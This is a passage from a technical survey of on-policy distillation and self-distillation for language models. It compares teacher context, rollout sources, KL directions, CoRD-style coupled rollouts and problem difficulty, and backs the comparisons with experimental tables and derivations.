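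| What the teacher read | KL on reasoning tokens | KL on answer tokens | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.022 | 0.527 | 18.98 |
| Reference solution | 0.059 | 0.353 | 20.83 |
| Correct student rollout, final answer removed | 0.070 | 0.125 | 25.83 |
| Correct student rollout | 0.075 | 0.253 | 27.50 |

When the teacher was given only the final answer, its predictions differed from the student's mainly on the answer itself and gave little guidance on how to reach it. A correct rollout with its final answer removed kept about 85 percent of its benefit, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) found something similar in a task that required arithmetic in base nine. When the teacher was given only the final result, it had to write the working itself, and neither the teacher nor the student learned to write it in base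 nine more than 4 percent of the time.

A correct rollout from the same student is one the student can already produce, which may be why it taught more than a reference solution. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because in another run of the same study, with one rollout per problem instead of eight, the reference solution gave 24.6 percent, which would more than halve the gap.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, asked how detailed the context should be. A large model rewrote each reference solution as three shorter hints that were not supposed to give the answer. One named a strategy, another described the problem without committing to a method, and the vaguest gave only the type of problem. The full solutions averaged 657 tokens, and the hints averaged between 18 and 39. The table shows the average of the students' best scores on three math competitions.

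| Student parameters | Untrained (%) | Full solution (%) | Strategy (%) | Description (%) | Problem type (%) | Final answer only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 35.9 | 43.9 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| 4 billion | 60.3 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 62.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

Shorter hints beat the full solution for the two larger students but not for the smallest. Tian and colleagues suggest that a weak model may need the worked steps because it can't reconstruct them from a brief hint, while a stronger one does better with some freedom. The differences are small, but they held up on average when the team reran the description and problem-type conditions with three seeds. The problem-type hint beat the full solution by 1.0 points at 4 billion parameters and 0.5 at 8 billion, and tied with it at 1.7 billion. The full solution moved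 the teacher's predictions furthest from the student's at every size, so a large KL at the start of training did not indicate a useful teacher.

For the larger students, giving the teacher only the final answer worked about as well as giving it the full solution, which the reconstruction rule would not predict. The main comparison lacks a control in which the teacher was given no hint, so part of the gain over the untrained models may come from the setup and not the hint. A study cited by Robert and Qader included that control, with a stronger model as the teacher. On C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, the student scored 63.0 percent when the teacher was given no hint, 59.5 percent when it was given the final answer, and 71.3 percent when it was given step-by-step hints that left out the calculations.

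Developers can also limit how much the context changes the teacher's behavior. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) describes a tradeoff in which an expert with more privileged information performs better but is harder to imitate. Its method therefore picks actions close to the informed expert's, but keeps their distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the same expert's distribution without the information.

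### Fading the help

If help during training can create dependence, an obvious remedy is to withdraw it gradually. MAESTRO does this without a schedule, because fewer paragraphs cross the threshold for teacher intervention as the student comes to agree with the teacher. The teacher's share of the text fell from about 16 percent to 5 percent during training. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a curriculum that starts with frequent takeovers and lowers their probability to zero, so the student writes everything by the end.

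Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested two methods that fade out the teacher's help. Guided OPD lets the teacher take fewer turns as training goes on, and TCOD-B2F starts the student partway through a successful teacher attempt and shortens that head start over time. Both beat conventional on-policy distillation in all five environments. On BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks, they reached 67.8 and 66.3 percent, compared with 43.1 percent for the conventional method. TCOD-B2F uses the teacher's text only as context, so a student can learn from such text, at least when its share shrinks. But no run kept the same help at a constant level, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fading from that of the help itself.

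The teacher's privileged context can also be reduced during training. Robert and Qader describe ATESD, a method in which a small controller adjusts how much of the reference solution the teacher sees based on how fast the student is improving. ATESD scored 0.95 to 2.33 points higher than always showing the teacher the whole solution. Robert and Qader note that nobody has tried changing the kind of help over time, from a full solution to a plan and then a hint.

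The timing of help also matters. Zhang, Tan and colleagues trained a copy of the student for 50 updates, returned the student to its starting point, and used the trained copy as its teacher for 25 updates. The student reached 41.3 percent when the copy taught it during the first 25 updates, 30.2 during the next 25, and 28.0 during the 25 after that, compared with 27.5 without the stronger teacher. The weaker original teacher supervised the remaining updates, so the student always had some help.

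None of these studies measured dependence directly. That would require training one student with constant help, one with fading help and one without, then continuing to train all three without help and testing them alone at intervals. Wang, Ren and colleagues, for instance, measured retention while the teacher was still intervening in training, so their results don't show how long a student keeps its gains after the takeovers stop.

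## Which solutions and hard problems do student rollouts miss?

On-policy distillation corrects a student only on text that the student writes. If a problem has two good solutions and the student almost never starts one of them, the teacher almost never scores it. Suppose the student tries a counting argument in one attempt out of 1,000. If training samples eight rollouts of that problem, the chance that at least one uses the argument is below 1 percent.

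Both the loss and the rollouts contribute to this gap. The student's rollout contains the prefix that the two solutions share, so a full-vocabulary loss can raise the probability of the first token where the missing solution differs, though reverse KL does so very slowly. The rest of the missing solution is absent from the training text whichever loss the developer uses, so the student gets no practice at finishing it.

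Students can often finish such a solution with some help. Li, Hou and colleagues selected problems that the teacher solved at least once in four attempts and the student never did. In another set of attempts, the student solved these problems 6.5 percent of the time. When the teacher chose the tokens at some of the forks and the student wrote the rest, the success rate rose to between 57.5 and 66.6 percent, depending on the threshold for the teacher to step in. On problems that neither model had solved, the same help raised the rate from 3.4 percent to at most 10.2 percent.

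### How CoRD steers a rollout

Before training, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoRD*, collected two fixed sets of prefixes for each student, one from the student's own rollouts and one from rollouts sampled with the teacher's probabilities. Across four students, the reverse KL between student and teacher was 1.5 to 2.4 times as large on the teacher's prefixes as on the student's own. After 40 steps, conventional on-policy distillation had reduced a 4-billion-parameter student's KL on the teacher's prefixes by 15.0 percent, and CoRD (coupled-rollout distillation) had reduced it by 21.7 percent.

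CoRD keeps the reverse-KL loss and changes only how the training text comes about. At each prefix, it combines the two models' next-token probabilities into a weighted geometric mean:

$$q_\alpha(v)=\frac{\pi_S(v)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_T(v)^{\alpha}}{\sum_u \pi_S(u)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_T(u)^{\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the mixture is the student, which gives ordinary on-policy distillation, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the teacher. The main experiments use 0.6. The program then writes each token as follows:

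1. The student proposes a token $a$, sampled from its own probabilities.
2. The program keeps $a$ with probability $q_\alpha(a)/\pi_S(a)$, or always if that ratio is above 1.
3. If it rejects $a$, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the mixture gives more probability than the student does, in proportion to the excess.
4. It appends the token to the response and moves on to the next position.

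The paper works through an example with three tokens and $\alpha=0.6$.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Mixture $q_\alpha$ | Chance of keeping a proposal | Excess over the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.356 | 0.59 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.344 | 1 | 0.044 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.301 | 1 | 0.201 |

The program rejects only proposals of A, so it replaces 0.6 × 0.41, or about 24 percent, of all proposals. It writes C in 82 percent of these cases and B in the rest. Token C, which the teacher prefers, now appears in 30 percent of rollouts instead of 10 percent.

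Sampling directly from the mixture would produce text with the same distribution, but starting from the student's proposal lets the program replace as few tokens as possible for a given mixture, and a researcher can count the replacements. The idea comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft its text. Replacements become rarer as the student moves closer to the teacher, without any schedule. For the 4-billion-parameter student, they fell from 6.9 to 4.9 percent of tokens over 80 steps. Chen, Qi and colleagues' blended rollouts, described earlier, use a similar compromise between the two models but need a third model to write the text.

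The choice of replacement matters. Chen, Li and colleagues compared CoRD with three other replacement rules. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, CoRD removed 44.4 percent of the KL on the teacher's prefixes, and ordinary on-policy distillation removed 37.4 percent. The other rules changed at least as many tokens as CoRD, but uniformly random tokens removed only 28.3 percent, tokens drawn from the student's average distribution 29.2 percent, and the teacher's samples at random positions 39.1 percent.

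### Gains by student and by problem difficulty

The team trained six base models as students, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher for the Qwen3 models and a 9-billion-parameter teacher for the Qwen3.5 models. The pass@1 and pass@8 columns below are averages over five math benchmarks. The last two columns show CoRD's gain in pass@16 over conventional on-policy distillation on two groups of problems, divided by how often the student solved them in 16 attempts before distillation.

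| Student (billions of parameters) | Pass@1, conventional (%) | Pass@1, CoRD (%) | Pass@8, conventional (%) | Pass@8, CoRD (%) | Gain on problems never solved before (points) | Gain on problems solved 1–3 times before (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 33.1 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 | 15.3 | 17.3 | 39.0 | 40.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 | 20.7 | 22.3 | 44.2 | 47.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
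| Qwen3.5, 0.8 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 | 16.0 | 16.9 | 35.7 | 37.5 | −0.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 43.5 | 44.7 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

CoRD scored higher on average for all six students, by 0.9 to 2.0 points in pass@1 and 1.2 to 3.4 in pass@8. Each student's largest pass@16 gain was on problems it had solved at most three times, as expected from the coverage argument. But pass@16 has little room to rise on other problems, because a student that solves a problem one time in four already has a pass@16 of 99 percent.

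The gains in average pass@16 are less consistent. Chen, Li and colleagues report gains of 3.0 points for the smallest Qwen3 student and 4.6 for the largest, but a loss of 0.1 for the middle one. Six more problems solved on AMC 2023, a set of 40, account for 3.0 of the 4.6 points.

CoRD also needs the teacher to run at every token as the response is generated, whereas the conventional method needs one teacher pass over the finished text. To account for this extra computation, the 2-billion-parameter student was also trained conventionally for twice as many steps. Its pass@1 fell from 16.0 to 15.1 percent, so longer training didn't close the gap with CoRD.

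In a test of different values of $\alpha$, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student reached a pass@1 of 20.7 percent when trained on its own text ($\alpha=0$), 22.3 percent on a mixture ($\alpha=0.6$) and 22.6 percent on teacher text alone ($\alpha=1$). Pass@16 was 50.3, 54.9 and 52.2 percent, respectively. With this loss, fully off-policy training did better than fully on-policy training on both measures, and the mixture had the widest coverage, as measured by pass@16. The rollouts were at most 320 tokens long, too short for compounding errors to do much harm, so the ordering may differ for longer responses.

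### Does the set of solvable problems grow?

A student can raise its average accuracy by solving familiar problems more reliably, without learning to solve any new ones. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, training each student on its own rollouts, and sampled 32 or 48 answers to each test problem before and after training. Most of the accuracy gain came from problems that the student could already solve sometimes. Problems that a student had never solved in the answers sampled before training made up 23 to 60 percent of the tests but supplied at most an eighth of the gain.

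In one set of runs, the students first learned to reason at length through SFT on short solutions from an outside source. After distillation, the two smaller students could solve fewer problems than before. The 1.7-billion-parameter student lost 11 problems and gained 3, and the smallest lost 22 and gained 9. Part of this loss comes from unfinished responses, since after distillation these students often no longer ended their reasoning. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter student's cut-off responses, 30 percent contained the correct value somewhere, compared with 4 percent expected by chance.

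Student rollouts can lead to new solutions, perhaps when the student is already close to them. The clearest example is the 4-billion-parameter student on AIME 2026, where the share of problems it solved at least once rose from 40 to 70 percent. Another set of students first went through SFT on the teacher's own correct solutions, and on-policy distillation then raised the share of problems they solved at least once by 13.4 points for the largest student, 10.3 for the middle one and 7.5 for the smallest. The paper attributes the rise for the two larger students to learning to write down their answers. The two smaller students still ended up behind their counterparts that had started from outside solutions.

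### Why reverse KL narrows the range of answers

Coverage also depends on how many continuations the student still gives substantial probability at each step. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens at which a model's entropy was at least 1.0, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely options. On competition problems, 18.5 percent of the teacher's tokens met this threshold, but only 6.8 percent of the distilled student's did. At many of these tokens, a solution can continue in several ways.

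Their remedy keeps reverse KL at every position and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8, so the student has to give some probability to each of the teacher's likely options. The table averages their published results for a 4-billion-parameter student over six math benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation (forward KL, teacher text) | 36.6 | 58.0 |
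| Conventional on-policy distillation | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| RL | 41.8 | 56.5 |
| On-policy distillation with added forward KL | 43.3 | 61.8 |

The student trained with off-policy distillation was the least accurate, but it solved more problems at least once in eight tries (pass@8) than the student trained with conventional on-policy distillation. For students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, conventional on-policy distillation did better on both measures. Adding forward KL improved pass@8 by 1.4 points for the smallest student and 2.4 points for the middle one.

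A bonus for high entropy worked less well than the forward-KL term. It kept the 1.7-billion-parameter student about as uncertain, but the student's predictions were further from the teacher's at the uncertain positions, and its accuracy was lower. The useful diversity consists of the alternatives to which the teacher assigns high probability.

Peng, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models*, fixed a set of positions where the teacher and student disagreed strongly and measured how much more probability the teacher gave to the token in the text than the student did. Conventional on-policy distillation reduced the number of gaps of 0.2 or more by 30 percent, but the share of positions with a gap of at least 0.8 rose from 3.83 to 4.48 percent. This is the pattern expected from the reverse-KL gradient.

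Peng and colleagues then added forward KL at the 20 percent of positions with the greatest disagreement. The share of severe gaps fell to 2.79 percent, and the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter student rose from 31.6 to 33.4 percent. Choosing positions by the teacher's entropy, as Jin and colleagues do, gave 32.1 percent. The choice of positions mattered less for a 4-billion-parameter student, which reached 45.2 percent with the new method, 44.5 with the entropy rule and 44.6 with conventional distillation.

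### Is the loss or the rollout responsible?

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, give a mathematical reason why forward KL keeps a student's options open. Suppose we multiply all the student's logits by a common factor. If training with forward KL has converged, a small change in that factor can't lower the loss. Using the forward-KL gradient $\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v)$, this means that, averaged over the training prefixes,

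$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v z_v\,\big(\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v)\big)\Big]=0$$

At any one prefix, the logit $z_v$ differs from $\log\pi_S(v)$ only by a constant, which drops out because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Replacing $z_v$ with $\log\pi_S(v)$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_T)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\text{forward KL}\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy. A converged student that can't match its teacher is therefore more uncertain than the teacher on average, by exactly the KL that remains. Reverse KL comes with no such guarantee, and in practice it usually lowers entropy.

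One study tested forward and reverse KL on both student and teacher rollouts, using a 0.6-billion-parameter student and three teachers. Forward KL always raised the student's entropy, and reverse KL always lowered it. Student rollouts gave slightly higher entropy than teacher rollouts, but the choice of loss had two to three times as large an effect. The study ran each setting only once, but Piskorz and colleagues also found that forward KL gave higher pass@10 at similar pass@1. The narrowing that researchers often attribute to on-policy distillation thus comes mainly from its usual loss, reverse KL. Student rollouts instead leave the student with too little practice on solutions it seldom starts.

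Self-distillation with privileged context can also narrow the range of solutions a student produces. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, set up a toy problem with 100 possible answers, including two separate groups of 25 correct ones. The teacher saw one of the student's correct answers and favored answers near it. The student settled on whichever group it had slightly preferred at the start, because that group supplied more of the examples shown to the teacher. RL kept both groups when it included a penalty for moving away from the original model. In Zhang, Tan and colleagues' comparison, a correct student rollout was the context that raised accuracy most, so the best context for average accuracy may also reduce coverage. Song and Zheng note that this kind of training can match RL at pass@1 and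 still trail it at pass@16.

### Do hard training problems help?

Hard problems can be useful for training even if student rollouts seldom come near a solution. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) sampled four teacher answers to each problem in a large math collection and made three training sets of 25,000 problems: those the teacher always solved, those it never solved, and a random selection. Students trained on the three sets reached nearly identical accuracy on six English-language math benchmarks, for every teacher–student pair tested.

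Filtering by the student's own success made little difference either. A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 41.4 percent whether it trained on all problems, only those it had failed four times, or only those it had solved four times. Dropping only the problems it always solved gave 42.0 percent. These results are also evidence against the suggestion, from a much smaller experiment by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, that training on failed problems makes a student worse.

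In *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on a single problem, repeated throughout training. They called a problem hard if the student and teacher together solved it less than 10 percent of the time, and easy if more than 90 percent. The table gives the student's average accuracy on six math benchmarks, which was 42.4 percent before training.

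| Difficulty of the training problems | One problem (%) | Eight problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| Medium | 49.8 | 52.2 |
| Hard | 50.9 | 53.6 |

The one-problem figures are averages over eight separate students. Training on the full set of about 17,000 problems gave 53.7 percent accuracy, so training on eight hard problems was enough to match that. Accuracy improved even when the student never solved its training problem.

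The advantage of hard problems came from their longer responses. In two comparisons, the harder problem gave 3.9 and 2.4 points more than the easier one, but the differences fell to 0.5 and −0.9 points when Hou and colleagues cut all responses to the same length. Training on longer responses kept the student closer to the teacher late in a response and taught it habits such as proposing an alternative approach. This fits the equal results of Li, Kong and colleagues, who attribute them to the student learning the teacher's way of reasoning rather than the answers to particular problems.

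These findings are compatible with CoRD's. Li, Kong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training problems and measured average accuracy on a common test, while Chen, Li and colleagues kept the training problems fixed and sorted the test problems by difficulty. A token-by-token loss doesn't need a correct final answer, so it can teach good habits even on a problem that goes unsolved. Those habits can make a student more reliable on problems it can solve but still leave it unable to find the key step in harder ones, as in *Solving Without Stopping*.

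The experiments also differ in how easily they can reveal what student rollouts miss. Every student in the difficulty comparison trained on its own rollouts, so the result doesn't show what teacher text would have added. These students were reasoning models that already scored well on many of the tests, while CoRD used base models with a pass@1 of at most about 21 percent before training. "Never solved" means that the teacher failed all four attempts. A teacher that solves a problem 20 percent of the time would fail all four 41 percent of the time, so the hard set probably contained many problems within the teacher's ability. A direct test would train students on each of the three sets and compare their pass@k on test problems they had never solved.

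### Choosing which teacher rollouts to add

Developers can also fill the gap with complete teacher solutions. *TREK* (2026) uses them only for prompts the student almost never solves, and accepts only solutions that pass a correctness check. The aim is for the student to sample a working approach at least occasionally, so that RL can strengthen it.

*On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds a teacher rollout to every training problem. Its method, BRTS, samples several teacher solutions and discards the incorrect ones. From the rest, it picks the solution whose tokens appear most often among the student's 16 most probable choices, so that the student can follow it more easily. If every solution is wrong, BRTS gives the teacher the correct answer and has it try once more to write a natural derivation. If that also fails, BRTS uses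 the incorrect solution closest to the student.

In BRTS, the student trains with reverse KL on one rollout of its own and with forward KL, weighted ten times as heavily, on the chosen teacher rollout. The comparison student trains with reverse KL on two of its own rollouts. In four attempts at each of the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests, the comparison student gave 79 correct answers out of 240. Adding a single unselected teacher rollout gave 76, and adding the best of four gave 83. A difference of four answers could easily be chance. BRTS also changes both the training text and the loss, so it's unclear which change helped.

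The hinted retry had a larger effect on coverage. With two ordinary teacher samples and a retry, the student's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7 to 30.0 percent, and the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose from 35.0 to 43.1 percent. On the easier AMC 2023, accuracy hardly changed.

The hinted retry is useful partly because the teacher's failures are concentrated on the same hard prompts, where further sampling adds little. One teacher sample was correct on 43 percent of training prompts, and at least one of four was correct on 67 percent. If the teacher had the same 43 percent chance on every prompt, at least one of four independent samples would be correct on about 90 percent. Two samples plus a hinted retry covered 70 percent of prompts, slightly more than four ordinary samples. However, a teacher that knows the answer may write a derivation with steps that the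 student could not find by itself.

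## What happens when teacher and student behave very differently?

When the teacher and student behave very differently, one of them has to work from text it would almost never write itself, whichever model writes the rollouts. Which model writes them matters little when the two behave alike, because they then write similar text.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* compares student-generated and teacher-generated rollouts in self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model as the student but also sees a worked reference solution. The gap between student and teacher therefore depends on how much that solution differs from what the model would have written without it.

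### Teaching a model to break a habit

Two of the study's five tasks are contradictory, meaning they follow a rule that conflicts with one the model already knows. The prompts never mention the new rule, so the student has to learn it during training. One task is arithmetic and algebra in base nine, where 7 + 5 = 13 instead of 12. The other gives directions on a grid with the compass turned by 90 degrees, so "one cell down" from (−2, 3) is (−3, 3) instead of (−2, 2). The three ordinary tasks are calling software tools, answering chemistry questions, and the same grid task with a normal compass.

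Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored very low on the contradictory tasks. It solved 91 percent of math problems in their usual form but 13 percent in base nine, and 26 percent of normal grid problems but 1.5 percent of rotated ones.

The team trained this model and the smaller Ministral 3 3B with every combination of two rollout sources, five speeds at which the teacher follows the student, and two KL directions. It ran these 20 configurations on both models and five tasks, with three learning rates and two seeds, for a total of 1,200 runs. It then tested the students without giving them the reference solution and measured retention on five general benchmarks.

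The team compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the teacher or the student wrote the rollouts. On the contradictory tasks, acquisition was a median of 8.0 points higher with teacher rollouts for Qwen and 8.3 points higher for Ministral. On the ordinary tasks, the gains were 0.5 and 2.2 points, and on chemistry Qwen learned more from its own rollouts. Retention differed by at most 0.9 points on either type of task.

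These medians include many settings where the student learned little from either source. The next table shows Qwen's results with forward KL at the teacher speed that gave the highest acquisition. It also includes SFT on the same reference solutions, at its best learning rate. Each cell gives acquisition, with retention in parentheses.

| Task | SFT | Teacher rollouts | Student rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
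| Tool calls | +25 (−3.4) | +28 (−2.3) | +27 (−1.7) |
| Chemistry | +36 (−5.7) | +33 (−0.8) | +36 (−2.4) |
| Grid, normal compass | +72 (−7.7) | +61 (−1.6) | +54 (−0.6) |
| Grid, rotated compass | +97 (−13.1) | +88 (−1.8) | +26 (−0.8) |
| Base-nine math | +59 (−7.9) | +51 (−2.8) | +34 (−3.3) |

With the rotated compass, the student gained 88 points from teacher rollouts and only 26 from its own. SFT usually learned the most, but it also lost the most on the general benchmarks, by as much as 20.6 points on Ministral. The table shows SFT at the learning rate that maximized acquisition, so the team also compared the best run of each combination of rollout source and KL direction with all the SFT runs. For 17 of 20 such runs on Qwen and 14 of 20 on Ministral, no SFT run did at least as well on both acquisition and retention.

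The team then investigated why the student learns so little from its own rollouts on the contradictory tasks. On 64 grid problems, they gave the teacher a partial solution written with the normal compass, as an untrained student would write it, and recorded the teacher's probability for the correct next move. For Qwen, this was 0.48 when the normal compass was correct and 0.15 when the rotated one was, even though the teacher's prompt contained the right solution. With the rotated compass, it rose to 0.39 when the partial solution was the teacher's own. Ministral showed the same pattern. The teacher tended to continue in whatever convention the text already used, so it gave weak guidance toward the new rule on student rollouts.

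### How fast should the teacher follow the student?

A teacher that has read the solution may still handle the new rule badly. The untrained Qwen teacher wrote only 18 percent of its calculations in base nine, counting just the steps that reveal which base it was using. Developers can let such a teacher improve along with the student by updating its weights $\theta^\star$ after every training step:

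$$\theta^\star_{i+1}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta^\star_i+\alpha\,\theta_{i+1}$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's weights and $\alpha$ is the coupling rate. The teacher stays frozen when $\alpha=0$ and is always a copy of the current student when $\alpha=1$. If the student stopped changing, the teacher would cover half the distance to it in about 14 steps with $\alpha=0.05$, and in between two and three steps with $\alpha=0.25$.

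The table gives the median change in points compared with a frozen teacher, over all five tasks.

| Coupling rate | Qwen acquisition | Qwen retention | Ministral acquisition | Ministral retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +4.0 | −0.1 | +4.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.05 | +6.4 | −0.3 | +9.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.10 | +6.8 | −0.3 | +5.8 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | +6.1 | −0.5 | −11.9 | −3.3 |

A moving teacher picks up the student's new skill and still has the solution in its prompt, so its targets improve. In base-nine math, Qwen wrote 7 percent of its calculations in base nine after training with a frozen teacher and 89 percent after training with a moving one ($\alpha=0.05$). But the teacher also picks up the student's mistakes and trains them back into the student. The medians pool three learning rates. At the highest rate, with teacher rollouts and forward KL, the fastest-moving teacher left Qwen at or below its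 untrained accuracy on every task.

The best speed for moving the teacher depended on the task. A frozen teacher was nearly the best choice for tool calls and chemistry, while the grid and base-nine tasks benefited most from a moving one. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether to freeze the teacher, since each tested only a few speeds on its own tasks.

The KL direction had the smallest typical effect on acquisition. Forward KL raised acquisition by a median of 0.8 points for Qwen and 0.4 for Ministral. It lowered Qwen's retention by 0.5 points and raised Ministral's by 0.2. For Qwen in base nine, giving a reverse-KL run its best moving teacher raised acquisition by 42.0 points and lowered retention by 0.6. Switching from reverse to forward KL with a frozen teacher raised acquisition by 5.8 points and lowered retention by 1.9. For Ministral on the same task, with each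 KL direction at its best teacher speed, forward KL scored 11.5 points higher than reverse KL on acquisition, with equal retention.

A third model, Gemma-4-12B, lost more than 15 points of retention with forward KL in base nine, but its results varied widely between seeds. Its teacher's outputs also included doubts about the base-nine arithmetic in the reference solution and often repeated the same text until they reached the length limit, so the team had to add an instruction not to correct the solution.

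### A model small enough to calculate exactly

The team also built a mathematical model of self-distillation in which it could set the size of the conflict directly. Responses have four tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of eight, so there are only 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 prefixes. The probability of reaching each prefix follows by direct calculation, with no need to sample text. Each prefix $s$ has a fixed random vector $\phi(s)$, and the next-token probabilities are

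$$p(\cdot\mid s)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W\phi(s)\big)$$

Training changes only the matrix $W$, which is like training only the last layer of a language model. The setting $\lambda$ controls how confident the model is in its old behavior, and $\kappa$ controls how much the privileged context helps. A third setting controls how similar the inputs of the old and new tasks are, and therefore how much the new training disturbs the old behavior.

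If $p_0$ is the untrained student and $r$ is the target behavior, the teacher starts as the mixture $q_0=(1-\kappa)p_0+\kappa r$. Its distance from the target is then

$$\mathrm{TV}(q_0,r)=(1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,r)$$

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With $\kappa=0.3$, the context removes 30 percent of the student's initial distance from the target. If the student is very confident in its old behavior, that distance is large, and so is the 70 percent that remains. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.625 to 5, the teacher's similarity to the target on the student's prefixes fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The language models showed a similar drop when the compass rotated.

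Teacher rollouts gave higher acquisition than student rollouts in 20 of the 21 settings tested with reverse KL. At $\kappa=0.6$, their advantage grew from 0.03 to 1.21 points as $\lambda$ rose from 0.625 to 2.5, then shrank to 0.32 at $\lambda=5$. With the most confident student and the strongest context, teacher rollouts brought the student 5.9 points closer to the target on prefixes the target behavior would visit, but no closer on prefixes the student itself visited. This is an example of distribution shift, and in this setting the student's distance from the target can be calculated on both sets of prefixes.

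The model also reproduced the rise and fall with the coupling rate. Strengthening the context and making the two tasks' inputs more alike changed the effect of forward KL from the pattern seen in Qwen to the one seen in Ministral, but no setting gave teacher rollouts as large an advantage as they had in the language models. The vectors $\phi(s)$ never change, so the model leaves out any learning in a network's earlier layers, which may account for some of the difference. The team did not measure the three settings in real language models, so developers can't yet use the model to choose which rollouts to use.

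### Teacher rollouts that ended in collapse

*Skill-SD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about teacher rollouts. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent on AppWorld, where it operates simulated apps, and on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The teacher was the same model, prompted with a short summary of what had worked and failed in an earlier attempt (a "skill"). Training combined RL with a small reverse-KL loss.

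With student rollouts, the agent solved 64.9 percent of the AppWorld tasks and 62.5 percent of the Sokoban puzzles when the teacher was synchronized with the student, and 49.1 and 50.0 percent when the teacher was frozen. With teacher rollouts, training started strongly and then collapsed on both benchmarks, whether the teacher was frozen or synchronized. Even before the collapse, the agent scored only 45.6 percent on AppWorld and 12.5 percent on Sokoban, where the untrained model scored the same.

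Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how easily an agent can recover from a mistake. An agent can usually try again after sending a wrong request to an app, but it can't get a box back out of a corner. This explanation fits the DAgger bound, whose factor $u$ grows when mistakes are hard to correct. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

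The loss may also have contributed to the collapse. Wang and colleagues used the one-token version of reverse KL, which on teacher text must weight each token by the student's probability for it divided by the teacher's. A token with probability 0.6 under the student and 0.02 under the teacher gets a weight of 30, while one with probabilities 0.09 and 0.9 gets 0.1. A few tokens can then dominate an update, and this gets worse as the two models' predictions diverge. The full-vocabulary losses in the base-nine study don't need this correction, so the collapse doesn't show that teacher text is harmful under every loss.

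Another collapse involves trajectory-refined distillation (TRD), which Jiang, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026). The student answers a problem, the teacher rewrites the answer, and the student trains on the rewritten text. Jiang and colleagues describe the rewritten text as staying within what the student could write. *Pass the Baton* (2026), which introduced Relay-OPD, classes TRD as off-policy because the teacher writes the text.

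The argument for rewriting student answers is that unedited student text can teach only the start of a correction, just as it can teach only the first token of a solution the student never generates. If the student writes "60 + 48 = 108" for 17 × 6, the teacher may favor "wait" at several positions in a row after "48", but the text never reaches "7 × 6 is 42". A rewritten answer can contain the whole correction.

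*TISD* (2026) reports a TRD run on biology questions that failed badly. The student and teacher were both Qwen3-8B, but the teacher had extra context. Between training steps 245 and 320, the student's accuracy fell from 64.8 percent to zero. Its average response grew from 282 tokens to the 8,192-token limit, and the teacher's grew from 270 to 8,167. In one response to a question about a protein's stability, the student repeatedly wrote that its answer agreed with a "reference solution" that its prompt did not contain.

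This is an extreme form of the imitation gap, since the student learned to write about information it couldn't see. In TRD's self-distillation version, the teacher also shares the student's weights, so a habit the student picks up can reappear in the next rewritten answer. The two response lengths grew in parallel, which fits such a loop. In the base-nine study, teachers that followed the student very quickly also failed, but slower ones worked well. Those teachers were also prompted to solve the problem rather than rewrite an answer, which may have kept remarks about the reference solution out of the text.

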